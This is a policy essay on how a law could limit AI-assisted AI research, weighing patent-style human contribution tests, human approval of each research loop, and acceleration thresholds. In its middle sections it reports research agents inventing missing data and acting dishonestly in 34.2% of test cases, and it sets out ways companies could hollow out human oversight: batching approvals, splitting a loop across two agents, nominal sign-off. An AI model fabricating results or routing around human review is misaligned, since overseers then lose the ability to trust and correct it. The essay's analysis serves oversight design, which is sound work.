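When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced measures that would sort requests by subject and make Claude less effective at those aimed at building frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, training software for many machines, or chip design. Willison reports that the measures would have been invisible to users and that Anthropic withdrew them after an outcry from researchers. Anthropic had expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It counted about 235,000 people in a sample of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and few of them were likely to be building frontier models. A subject filter could therefore leave nearly all users unaffected, but within AI companies it would restrict routine engineering, such as writing a data loader, as well as work on new ideas.

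The measures also applied to customers, while Anthropic went on using its best model for its own research. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who opposes slowing AI down, argued that a company that wanted a slowdown should instead stop using the top-ranked model for frontier work and let everyone else have it. Howard said the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But it still could, because the company could keep working with its second-best model and its rivals could use the best one to overtake it.

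On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on Astra, its strongest model, to more secure computing environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction covered experiments on Astra, not research that Astra carried out, but a waiting period like the one Dario Amodei proposes could have a similar effect. Agents built on the older model would take over the experiments, so the wait would slow research only to the extent that those agents were worse at it.

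## Human contribution tests from patent and copyright law

Patent and copyright offices already have to decide whether a person or a machine made something, and the drafter of a ban could borrow their methods. Under a human contribution test, AI-assisted AI research would stay legal as long as a person supplied enough of each improvement to count as its author. American law offers detailed models for this test, which courts mostly developed in disputes between people, long before language models existed.

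### Who conceived the invention

Every application for a US patent must name the inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, filed two applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused them in 2020, and the federal appeals court for patent cases agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being, and the court found no sign that Congress meant anything else. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance.

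The ruling did not depend on what DABUS could do. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) acknowledges that an AI system may perform acts that would count as inventorship if a person performed them.

Courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention. Conception means forming a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete, working invention. The inventor must have a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. The solution must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation. Making the invention work is called reduction to practice, and doing this for someone else's idea doesn't make a person an inventor. In one dispute over a dog harness, Verhoef had seen that he needed a way to connect the harness's cord to the dog's toes, and Lamb proposed how to do it. Verhoef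 could not be the sole inventor, because Lamb's solution was itself a significant contribution.

When several people work on an invention, courts apply the Pannu factors, which take their name from a 1998 case. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention,
2. make a contribution whose quality is "not insignificant" when measured against the full invention, and
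3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Anyone who fails one of these factors is not an inventor. In its February 2024 guidance, the USPTO extended the factors to a single person working with an AI system. Under that guidance, a person had to contribute significantly to every claim, one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.

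The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this that November and does not appear to have been replaced since. The office reasoned that the Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors, and an AI system isn't a person. It treats AI as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, even when the AI generates ideas. If one person used AI, the only question is whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

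As written, the new standard is harder for a lone inventor to meet, since contributing a significant part of the idea used to be enough and now the person must have had all of it in mind. It may be easier to meet in practice, because the office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors and no longer compares their contribution with the machine's. The 2025 text also does not settle the case in which the AI finds the complete solution and the person understands it only afterwards. That case matters more as agents improve. PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) describes agents that are starting to generate inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them.

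### Prompts, selection and modification

Thaler brought a parallel case about a picture made by another of his systems, the Creativity Machine. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Several of the act's provisions, such as a copyright term of the author's life plus 70 years, make sense only for people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, but the Court did not endorse it. The Court can still consider human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*).

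Thaler had credited the machine alone, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report. According to its summary, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and prompts alone don't achieve this with current technology. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) explains that a person can still get protection by selecting or arranging AI-generated material in a sufficiently creative way, or by modifying it enough.

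Rewriting a prompt many times doesn't help establish authorship either. The report, as quoted in the National Law Review, compares this to "re-rolling" dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them.

Jason Allen is challenging this position in court. He entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, an image generator, picked one result, retouched it in Photoshop and won a state art competition with it. Allen compares the software to a camera, while the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to a collector who gives a painter general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. The office would have registered Allen's own edits if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he refused. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running list of coverage,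 showed no ruling as of June 2026.

Two precedents in the government's brief show what the office means by control. In 1884, the Supreme Court accepted a photographer as the author of a portrait because he had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light. In 1989, another court denied authorship to a woman who had told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform but had written none of the code. An engineer who describes a training method to an agent is in much the same position as that woman.

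British copyright law is more generous. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation as the author. Someone in Thaler's position would have a good claim under that wording. The British government has since consulted on abolishing the rule.

### A faster optimiser

A drafter could turn the 2024 patent guidance into a rule for AI research:

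> A developer may use an AI system to improve an AI system only if, for each improvement, at least one person made a significant contribution to its conception.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a faster optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text. The agent writes 400 variants, trains a small model with each, and returns a list ranked by how quickly the loss fell. The engineer picks the top variant, and the company uses it in its next large training run.

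The engineer first has to show a significant contribution to conception. Under the USPTO's 2024 principles, a person who only presents a problem to an AI system, such as by asking for a faster optimiser, may not be an inventor of the answer. A prompt written to draw out a particular solution could count as a significant contribution. "Shrink the correction whenever two successive batches disagree" would be a much better candidate than "make it faster".

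Under the same principles, a person who merely recognises an AI's output as an invention is not necessarily an inventor, particularly when its usefulness would be apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. A ranked list makes the usefulness of the top result apparent to nearly anyone, so recognising that result is not enough to support the claim.

Patent law allows that in unpredictable fields, an inventor may be able to complete the conception only through a successful experiment. Machine learning is surely one of these fields, but here the agent both had the idea and ran the experiment. The engineer would have a stronger claim after doing further work on the winner. In a 2020 case about cancer treatment, a court accepted as a joint inventor a scientist who had found protein sequences with an automated database search and then run experiments to find out which tumours expressed the protein.

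The engineer must also show that the contribution was of some quality compared with the whole invention. Taking the top entry from a ranked list adds no more than one line of code could. The engineer would add more by weighing something the ranking left out, such as memory use, or by checking whether the top result was luck. With 400 tries, chance alone could put the top result about three standard deviations above the average.

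The remaining factor excludes people who only explain what is already known. An engineer who only told the agent how popular optimisers work would fail it, and the engineer in this case did not explain even that much.

So the engineer fails on every count, and the company may not use the optimiser. The 2025 patent standard probably leads to the same result, because the engineer had not conceived of the winning variant before the agent produced it. The Copyright Office would presumably compare the 400 attempts to rolling dice and find no human authorship. A British-style rule would accept the engineer because they arranged for the work to happen. But it would also accept a manager who starts a system that designs and trains its successor alone, so it would restrict as little as the loosest reading of "assistance" in the 2024 red line.

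The table applies the draft rule to all seven reference cases.

| Reference case | Result under the draft rule |
| --- | --- |
| Code autocompletion | Allowed if the programmer already knows what the line should do |
| Hyperparameter search | Unclear, since a person chose the ranges but nobody had the winning value in mind |
| Architecture search by a trained controller | Probably allowed, since people built the controller and its list of options for this problem |
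| Training on AI-generated data or feedback | Allowed if the improvement is the training recipe, doubtful if it is what the model learned from the data |
| AI-written training code that a person reviews | Allowed if the engineer proposed the method, doubtful if the agent did |
| Automated experiment loop | Forbidden unless a person contributed a specific idea |
| Autonomous construction of a successor | Forbidden, unless building the first system counts as a contribution |

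The rule has the advantage of restricting the last two cases but not autocompletion, which several published proposals don't clearly do. The doubt about hyperparameter search is a minor problem, and exempting searches in which no general-purpose model proposes the candidates would remove it. Reviewed code is a bigger problem, because a commit log doesn't show whether the engineer or the agent had the idea.

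The doubt in the last row comes from another of the 2024 principles. Building or training an AI to solve one specific problem may be a large enough contribution to make someone an inventor of the solution. This is sensible for a chemist who trains a model to find one kind of molecule. But an AI company could use the same principle to argue that the people who trained its optimiser-finding agent contributed significantly to every optimiser it finds. Training a general-purpose model probably wouldn't qualify, but companies could easily train specialised ones.

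The engineer could also easily fix their own failure by including one plausible trick in the next request and having the agent build it into all 400 variants. If the trick helps, a person has contributed to the conception of the winning variant, and nothing else in the process has to change.

### Rewards and risks

That loophole exists because patent and copyright law have a different purpose, which is to decide who, if anyone, deserves an exclusive right. The USPTO justified its 2024 guidance by the need to reward human ingenuity without "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity". One qualifying human is enough for that purpose, so once the office has found one, it has no reason to ask how much of the remaining work the AI did.

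The draft rule doesn't limit the speed of research, which matters a great deal to someone who fears that AI will progress too fast. Suppose agents let each researcher turn eight ideas into tested improvements in the time that one used to take. Research would go eight times as fast, but it would still satisfy the rule because every improvement would have a human author.

Authorship is also a poor guide to whether anyone understands an improvement. Conception requires something close to understanding, because an inventor must be able to describe the invention with particularity, but a person can describe a training method precisely without knowing what it will do to a model. Cloud and colleagues designed every step of the experiment in which one model passed on harmful behaviour through correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They would count as its authors under any of these tests,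 yet nobody could have predicted the harm by reading the solutions.

The rule could also prohibit methods that people understand well. If the engineer spent six months studying the agent's optimiser until they could predict its behaviour, that might still not count as a contribution to conception, and the company would then have to shelve one of the best-understood methods it had. A rule meant to keep people in control should not allow a half-understood method because a person contributed an idea to it while prohibiting a well-understood one.

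Applicants also have a strong incentive to overstate the human contribution. Allen's application didn't mention AI, and the Copyright Office found out because the picture had attracted national press coverage. Allen then declined to disclose the prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick. In its 2024 guidance, the USPTO reminded patent applicants that they must disclose evidence that an AI system made a named inventor's supposed contribution, but it expected that they would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship.

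This is workable in patent law because other people have an incentive to check. A company sued over a patent will look hard for proof that the named inventor didn't invent anything. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) therefore argues that buyers should treat uncertain attribution as a separate risk when pricing AI-assisted inventions. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable reason, or the access, to challenge its account of who thought of an unpublished training method.

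The consequences of an error also differ. If a patent claim fails because it has no human inventor, nobody owns the invention, but everyone can still use it. Under the draft rule, a wrong decision would stop useful research or let a dangerous step go ahead. The decision would also have to come before the training run, whereas Allen applied to register copyright in a single picture in September 2022 and was still in court more than three years later.

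Finally, the USPTO deliberately disregards how capable the AI is when it applies American patent law. Its 2025 guidance treats AI systems as tools "regardless of their sophistication". When the office asked for comments in 2023, patent lawyers disagreed about how much AI could contribute. The American Intellectual Property Law Association said people still make the core inventive decisions. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, thought AI was becoming able to make patentable contributions when a person had only pointed it at a problem. The USPTO's approach works for patents because the office doesn't have to measure the machine's share. A safety regulator needs that measurement, and nobody makes it under this approach. Even when a foreign patent application names an AI system as a joint inventor, the matching US application must list only the people.

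### A name for every change

The best argument for the human contribution test is that it would at least attach a person's name to each change. Companies can do this with little effort. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) already advises them to document human contributions and organise their work so that the inventors are clearly identifiable. The Copyright Office's disclaimer is even simpler, since a few words such as "new artwork" and "some preexisting material" can be enough. An AI company could attach a similar note to every change in its training code, with the name of the person responsible and a line on what the AI supplied.

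A regulator who adopted this test could also draw on court rulings in many hard cases, including those of people who posed the problem, gave detailed directions, supplied a crucial ingredient or merely approved the result. No other proposed line between AI-assisted research and self-improvement has a comparable body of decisions behind it.

A strict human contribution test might slow research. If a person had to have the complete solution in mind before any agent began testing, as the traditional conception standard suggests, progress could go no faster than people could think of solutions. But people usually have more ideas than they can test, so agents could speed up research a great deal before reaching that limit. The test would also forbid much ordinary work, such as ablations, which teams run because they can't tell in advance which changes will help.

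The argument from precedent is weaker than it looks because the decisions mostly concern human collaborators, contractors and employees, who can testify in court. The USPTO also calls the inventorship inquiry "highly fact intensive" and acknowledged in 2024 that there was no bright-line test for AI-assisted inventions. An agency with months to examine each application can work this way, but AI companies now change their code too often for anyone to conduct such an inquiry into each change.

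The argument from responsibility still holds, but it doesn't depend on authorship. Under the 2024 principles, owning or overseeing an AI system does not make a person the inventor of what it creates, so patent law already separates responsibility from invention. A safety rule could require responsibility directly. For each change to a model's design or training, a named person would have to describe the change as specifically as patent law requires of an inventor, state which parts an AI system proposed, and keep the agent's transcript. The engineer with the 400 optimisers could comply by reading the winning code and repeating the test on fresh runs, regardless of who had the idea.

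Such a rule would give investigators a starting point after an accident and would record the AI's share of the work, which patent files leave out. It would not limit how fast AI improves AI, and the human review could be nominal if a hurried engineer signed descriptions that an agent had written. It is therefore better suited to a reporting duty, like the one in the Whitesides–Harrigan bill, than to marking where a ban begins.

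## Degree of autonomy as the test

A rule about autonomy needs only a record of who decided what and when, whereas an authorship rule depends on who had an idea, which a company may be unable to reconstruct. Each cycle of AI research consists of proposing a change to a model or its training, implementing it, running an experiment, evaluating the result and selecting what to keep as the starting point for the next cycle. Loop closure is the number of these steps that run without a human decision. Under the autonomy test, research becomes illegal when the whole cycle repeats without a human decision.

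The attraction is that a person who must decide something in every round can stop the process, no matter who had the ideas. Applied literally, the test gives these results:

| Reference case | Steps without a human decision | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code autocompletion | None, since the programmer accepts or ignores each line | Allowed |
| Hyperparameter search | All, within ranges that a person set | Forbidden |
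| Architecture search by a trained controller | All, within building blocks that people chose | Forbidden |
| Training on AI-generated data or feedback | Some or all, depending on the method | Allowed for a single round of distillation, forbidden for methods that repeat unattended |
| AI-written training code that a person reviews | Implementing, and sometimes proposing | Allowed |
| Automated experiment loop | All except selecting | Allowed |
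| Autonomous construction of a successor | All | Forbidden |

A test based on degree of autonomy gets some cases backwards. It forbids Hyperband, a hand-written program that tries random settings and stops the bad runs early, but allows AI agents to do a whole research project as long as a person picks from the final list. Even ordinary training fails the test, because it repeats the same correction step for weeks with nobody deciding anything.

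A narrower definition of a round would fix this. A round could be a change to the recipe (the design, data, code or settings) that a general-purpose model proposes and that later work builds on. This would exclude hyperparameter search, the old controllers and ordinary training. It would also exclude self-play within a single training run, so a drafter worried about self-play would need a separate limit, for instance on computation.

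*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, a post on an AI risk forum, argues for such a rule in terms from control theory. A closed-loop system feeds its results back into its own behaviour, while an open-loop system needs somebody else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to apply judgement. The post proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, and includes a guess that this would make the world perhaps 20% safer. One commenter replied that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, so the rule would have to apply only to AI development.

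Of the weaknesses the post lists in its own proposal, the most practical for a drafter is that two open-loop systems can combine to form a closed one. One agent could propose and implement changes and then stop, and another could evaluate them, select among them and stop, with a simple script passing files between the two. The company's process would then repeat the cycle even though neither agent does, so the rule has to cover the whole process.

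### Grading the loop

Chen and colleagues' survey sorts 1,250 papers by what a system improves and by how closed its loop is. In the first grouping, 393 papers concern systems that improve while in use, for example by revising their answers or adding to their own tools. Another 340 concern models that train on data or rewards they generate, 318 concern better evaluators, 139 concern systems that do AI research, and 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

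Loop closure has three grades. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, a program or a model scores the changes automatically, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers are in the middle grade. Closed loops are rare in every category and rarest in automated research, though Chen and colleagues give no count. They also warn that work inside the leading companies is visible only when a company publishes it, so the most advanced systems are the most likely to be missing.

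*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) is the closest example found of a closed loop in model development. In this system, agents ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. They proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. The model placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. People set the objective and the range of options beforehand but made no decisions during the four rounds, so the autonomy test would forbid the system.

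In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of autonomy for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then tells the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

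On this scale, a ban on research "without a human decision" has to begin somewhere around level 6, where it is unclear whether failing to veto counts as a decision. An engineer who sleeps through the veto period, for example, has not made a decision. Requiring an affirmative act would settle the question by putting the line between levels 5 and 6.

In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues published a revised version that rates automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This fits research agents better than a single rating does, because an agent may do all the analysis and still need permission to start a run. Neither version covers how many actions one approval can authorise, which matters in a research loop as much as the level of automation.

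### Which decision, and on what information

*EvoTrainer* (2026) is a working example of a research loop that is only partly automated. People set up the task, the benchmark, the data and the computers. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes the first working version of the training program, analyses the results, searches for outside information and proposes what to do next. The agent can draft a training run and recommend which version of the model to keep, but a person must approve the launch and confirm the choice.

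Both of these are sensible places for a legal requirement. A launch and the adoption of a new version are distinct events that use a measurable amount of computation, so an inspector could find either in a log. Of the other steps, people are happiest to delegate implementation, and requiring a person to do the proposing would bring back the disputes over authorship.

Evaluation is the hardest step to classify. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential kind of closed loop is one that rewrites its own definition of "better". Something a little like this happened in *A-Evolve-Training*. Partway through, new candidates set records on the system's internal score but did no better on the external one. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. A good researcher would have done the same, but a rule that reserved changes in evaluation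 for people would have made the system stop and wait for a person.

There is still a good reason to reserve them for people, because a person who doesn't control the score can't tell whether the loop is making progress towards anything they want. People may also have an advantage here for some time. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two kinds of judgement in AI research separately. The first is whether a gain in a small experiment will hold at full scale, and the second is whether the score reflects real value. The second is hard to train because the feedback is slow and hard to measure. If AI improves slowly at it, the model's forecast for AI that outperforms top experts is February 2029. If AI improves at it as fast as at the first, the forecast is June 2027. The 20-month gap depends on an assumption about one skill, so it is better read as a sign of how much this step matters than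 as a forecast.

The approver also needs better evidence than the agent's own summary. Chen and colleagues describe ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who saw only the finished papers rated the best agent's work as highly as an average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and data, and human reviewers, found this rating too generous. In another test they describe, seven leading models faced situations in which admitting failure was the only honest answer, and they acted dishonestly 34.2% of the time. When data was missing, all seven made some up, and only some admitted it.

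An approval rule should therefore give the reviewer the code, the raw results and a list of the runs that failed. The order of work matters too. A study of economics research that Chen and colleagues cite found that reliability depended less on the model's ability than on how people and machines divided the work, including whether people committed to their choices in advance. For a training experiment, committing in advance could mean writing down, before anyone sees the scores, which result would justify keeping a change.

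### "Solely" automated

European data protection law has already had to decide when a human is really making a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the wording that applied in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank that refuses a loan automatically needs a legal exception, such as the customer's explicit consent. If one human click were enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated, any bank could avoid the rule by having an employee click to confirm each refusal.

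The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, the credit score was not a decision, and the lender's separate decision might involve a person.

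The court rejected this. Article 22 applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and an insufficient one led to refusal "in almost all cases". So the score itself was the automated decision. The court said a narrower reading would have let companies get around Article 22 and left a gap in protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain the score and the bank would not have known how to.

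The same question arises when an engineer approves the top entry in an agent's ranking of 400 optimisers. If a single human decision is enough, the loop is open. But by the court's reasoning, if engineers almost always adopt the top entry, the ranking is itself the decision and the loop is closed. European data protection authorities similarly don't count it as human involvement when someone routinely applies automated results without influencing the outcome. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

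This is a much better rule than counting clicks, but it is harder to apply. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the credit score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The legal status of a research agent would likewise depend on how engineers used it. If they came to trust it more, the company's research could become prohibited without any change to its code.

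The court also did not put a number on "almost all". A high approval rate could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the agent is good. If 95% of an agent's proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them, and a reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%. Over 200 proposals the difference is ten rejections, and an inspector could interpret those only by knowing how many proposals were bad. A more direct check would be to plant proposals with known faults and record how many the reviewers catch.

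Enforcement of Article 22 also relies on somebody to complain, although the article is a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. OQ filed a complaint in October 2018, and the judgment came more than five years later. A person refused a loan by an automated system at least knows about the refusal. Nominal approval inside an AI company has no comparable victim to complain, so a research ban would need inspectors from the start.

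### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Planted faults are worth the trouble because people tend to defer to automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed problems that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

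The participants were watching a few instruments, and they could see correct evidence whenever a recommendation was wrong. A researcher who reviews an agent's experiment usually has a harder job, because the evidence against the result may be in a discarded run. The modest conclusion that carries over is that adding a person to a good automated system doesn't combine the machine's judgement with the full judgement of a person working alone.

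The volume of work makes deference more tempting. With 25 agent hours for each eight-hour human day, a researcher at OpenAI who did nothing but check agents could spend about 19 minutes on each agent hour. At five minutes each, checking a hundred overnight experiments by an agent like Karpathy's would take more than eight hours, and five minutes is barely enough to read the change and its score.

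AI reviewers can do some of the checking, and Anthropic already uses one. But if the person sees only what the AI reviewer flags, their approval draws strongly on its choice of what to flag. A drafter would have to accept that people can genuinely review fewer changes than agents can produce, so requiring their approval would begin to slow the work.

### One human day per round

Critics of the autonomy test can point out that a loop with human approval may be nearly as fast, and as poorly understood, as one without it. *A-Evolve-Training* would have been legal if a person had approved each of its four rounds. If the work took four weeks and each approval added a day, it would have finished in 32 days instead of 28 and produced the same model. Approval also doesn't guarantee that the approver knows why the new recipe works.

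The usual reply is that required human decisions cap the speed of the cycle, however fast the machines are. If a round takes m days of machine time and the decision takes h days, and the machines wait for it, the number of rounds in a year is

N = 365 / (m + h)

With h set at one day, the effect depends almost entirely on m:

| Machine time per round | Rounds a year without approval | Rounds a year with approval | Slowdown |
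| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 37 | 33 | 1.1 times |
| 1 day | 365 | 183 | 2 times |
| 2.4 hours | 3,650 | 332 | 11 times |
| 5 minutes | 105,120 | 364 | 289 times |

The approval requirement slows research only a little when rounds are long and a great deal when they are short. This suits a rule against runaway improvement, because only a fast loop can improve faster than its supervisors can follow. Suppose that each round makes the system 0.1% better and the gains multiply. With rounds of 2.4 hours, a year of work would make the system 38 times as good without approval and 1.39 times as good with it. Real gains would probably shrink as the easy ones ran out, which would narrow the difference.

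A company could easily loosen the cap, though, by saving up its changes and seeking approval for ten at once. At 2.4 hours per round, ten rounds take a day of machine time, so adding a day for approval slows the work only twofold instead of elevenfold. With a hundred changes per approval, the slowdown is 1.1 times. The cap therefore works only if the law also limits how much one approval covers, and the natural limit is what a person can properly examine in the time available.

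A company could also have a hundred engineers each approve a different change on the same day, then combine the changes that evening. Requiring one day per round limits only how many improvements can build on one another in sequence. Agents could even begin the next round in anticipation of approval, unless the rule stopped them from building on a change before someone had accepted it.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. The proposed limit is a delay that does not require any particular human decision before it ends. Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines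 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could get longer.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI timelines. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Each delay is only two to three times as long as the wait because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

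In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström reaches the same verdict with a rougher calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would delay them by 84 days, but only if all other work stopped during each wait. In Gould and Bostock's model, the delay is less than half as long.

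Unlike a fixed wait, a required human decision lets a person say no. It also applies to every model a company uses, so the company could not avoid it by switching to last month's version. But it restrains slow, expensive rounds least, and those may include training the successor itself. For such rounds, the rule's value lies in what the person learns during the day. ronbodkin treats human accountability and understanding as extra work that takes up researchers' time, alongside implementing, judging experiments and overseeing agents. A law could require that work directly by making the approver predict the result of a change before the run and explain any large miss before the next one.

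The strictest workable version of the test would forbid an agent from starting a large run, adopting a new version or altering the score until a named person had examined a limited set of changes. It would also check the reviewers by planting faults for them to find. *EvoTrainer* already has the first two gates and would need modest changes to comply. *A-Evolve-Training* would need a person at each of its four rounds, which would add a few days. Neither would have to give up any of its capability gains.

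## Size of the capability gain as the test

If the main concern is the speed of AI progress, a rule could limit that speed directly instead of specifying who must approve what. AI help would stay legal until the acceleration factor exceeded a fixed limit. The acceleration factor is the speed of progress with AI help divided by the speed without it. At a factor of 2, a company makes in one year the progress that would have taken it two years without AI.

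Such a limit applies to a whole company, so it can't sort the seven reference cases into permitted and prohibited. Below the limit, even an autonomously built successor is legal. Above it, the company has to give up some AI help, but it can choose to switch off either its experiment loops or its autocompletion.

The test covers a danger that the autonomy test misses. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. At a company where this happened, people might still make a decision in every round while its models improved at twice the old rate.

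### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading AI companies' voluntary safety policies already include thresholds of this kind. Crossing one usually commits the company to stronger safeguards or more reporting, though OpenAI's highest level also requires a halt.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. The two readings differ greatly because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the rate at which AI improves.

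A newer version took effect in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

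In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. By early November, the company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

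OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 fits that description fairly well. The "Critical" level requires either a research agent better than human scientists or sustained progress from one generation of models to the next at five times OpenAI's 2024 pace. At that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard.

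The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two thresholds for AI research. One concerned the speed of progress and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The other concerned AI that could do the work of a whole research team at about the same cost. Google placed Gemini 4 Argon below both of its current thresholds.

A workshop of 20 experts produced two more thresholds, which Clymer and colleagues set out in 2025. A company reaches Threshold One when removing AI agents from its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Agents reach Threshold Two when they could improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computation of a leading training run and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic here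 means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues think Threshold Two may never be crossed, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

The comparison with layoffs is appealing because managers have some sense of what losing half their staff would mean, but it is still a thought experiment. A company that laid off half its researchers would keep the best ones, so it would lose less than half its output. A company that switched off its agents might lose more than the agents had added, because its staff would be left with a lot of code that no person had written.

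### From faster tasks to faster progress

Most evidence about AI help concerns single tasks, and a drafter needs a way to get from there to the speed of a whole company. The simplest is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for programs that run partly in parallel:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and agents do 60 days of the work ten times faster. Those 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 remain, and the project takes 46 days. The overall speed-up is 100/46, or about 2.2. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the speed-up would be only 2.5.

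The share p has to be the fraction of time that the accelerated part of the work took before AI. In the example, that part now takes 6 of the 46 days, or 13%. An inspector who timed people today and put 13% into the formula would get a speed-up of 1.13, about half the true figure. By 2026 few people at AI companies could say how they would divide their days without agents.

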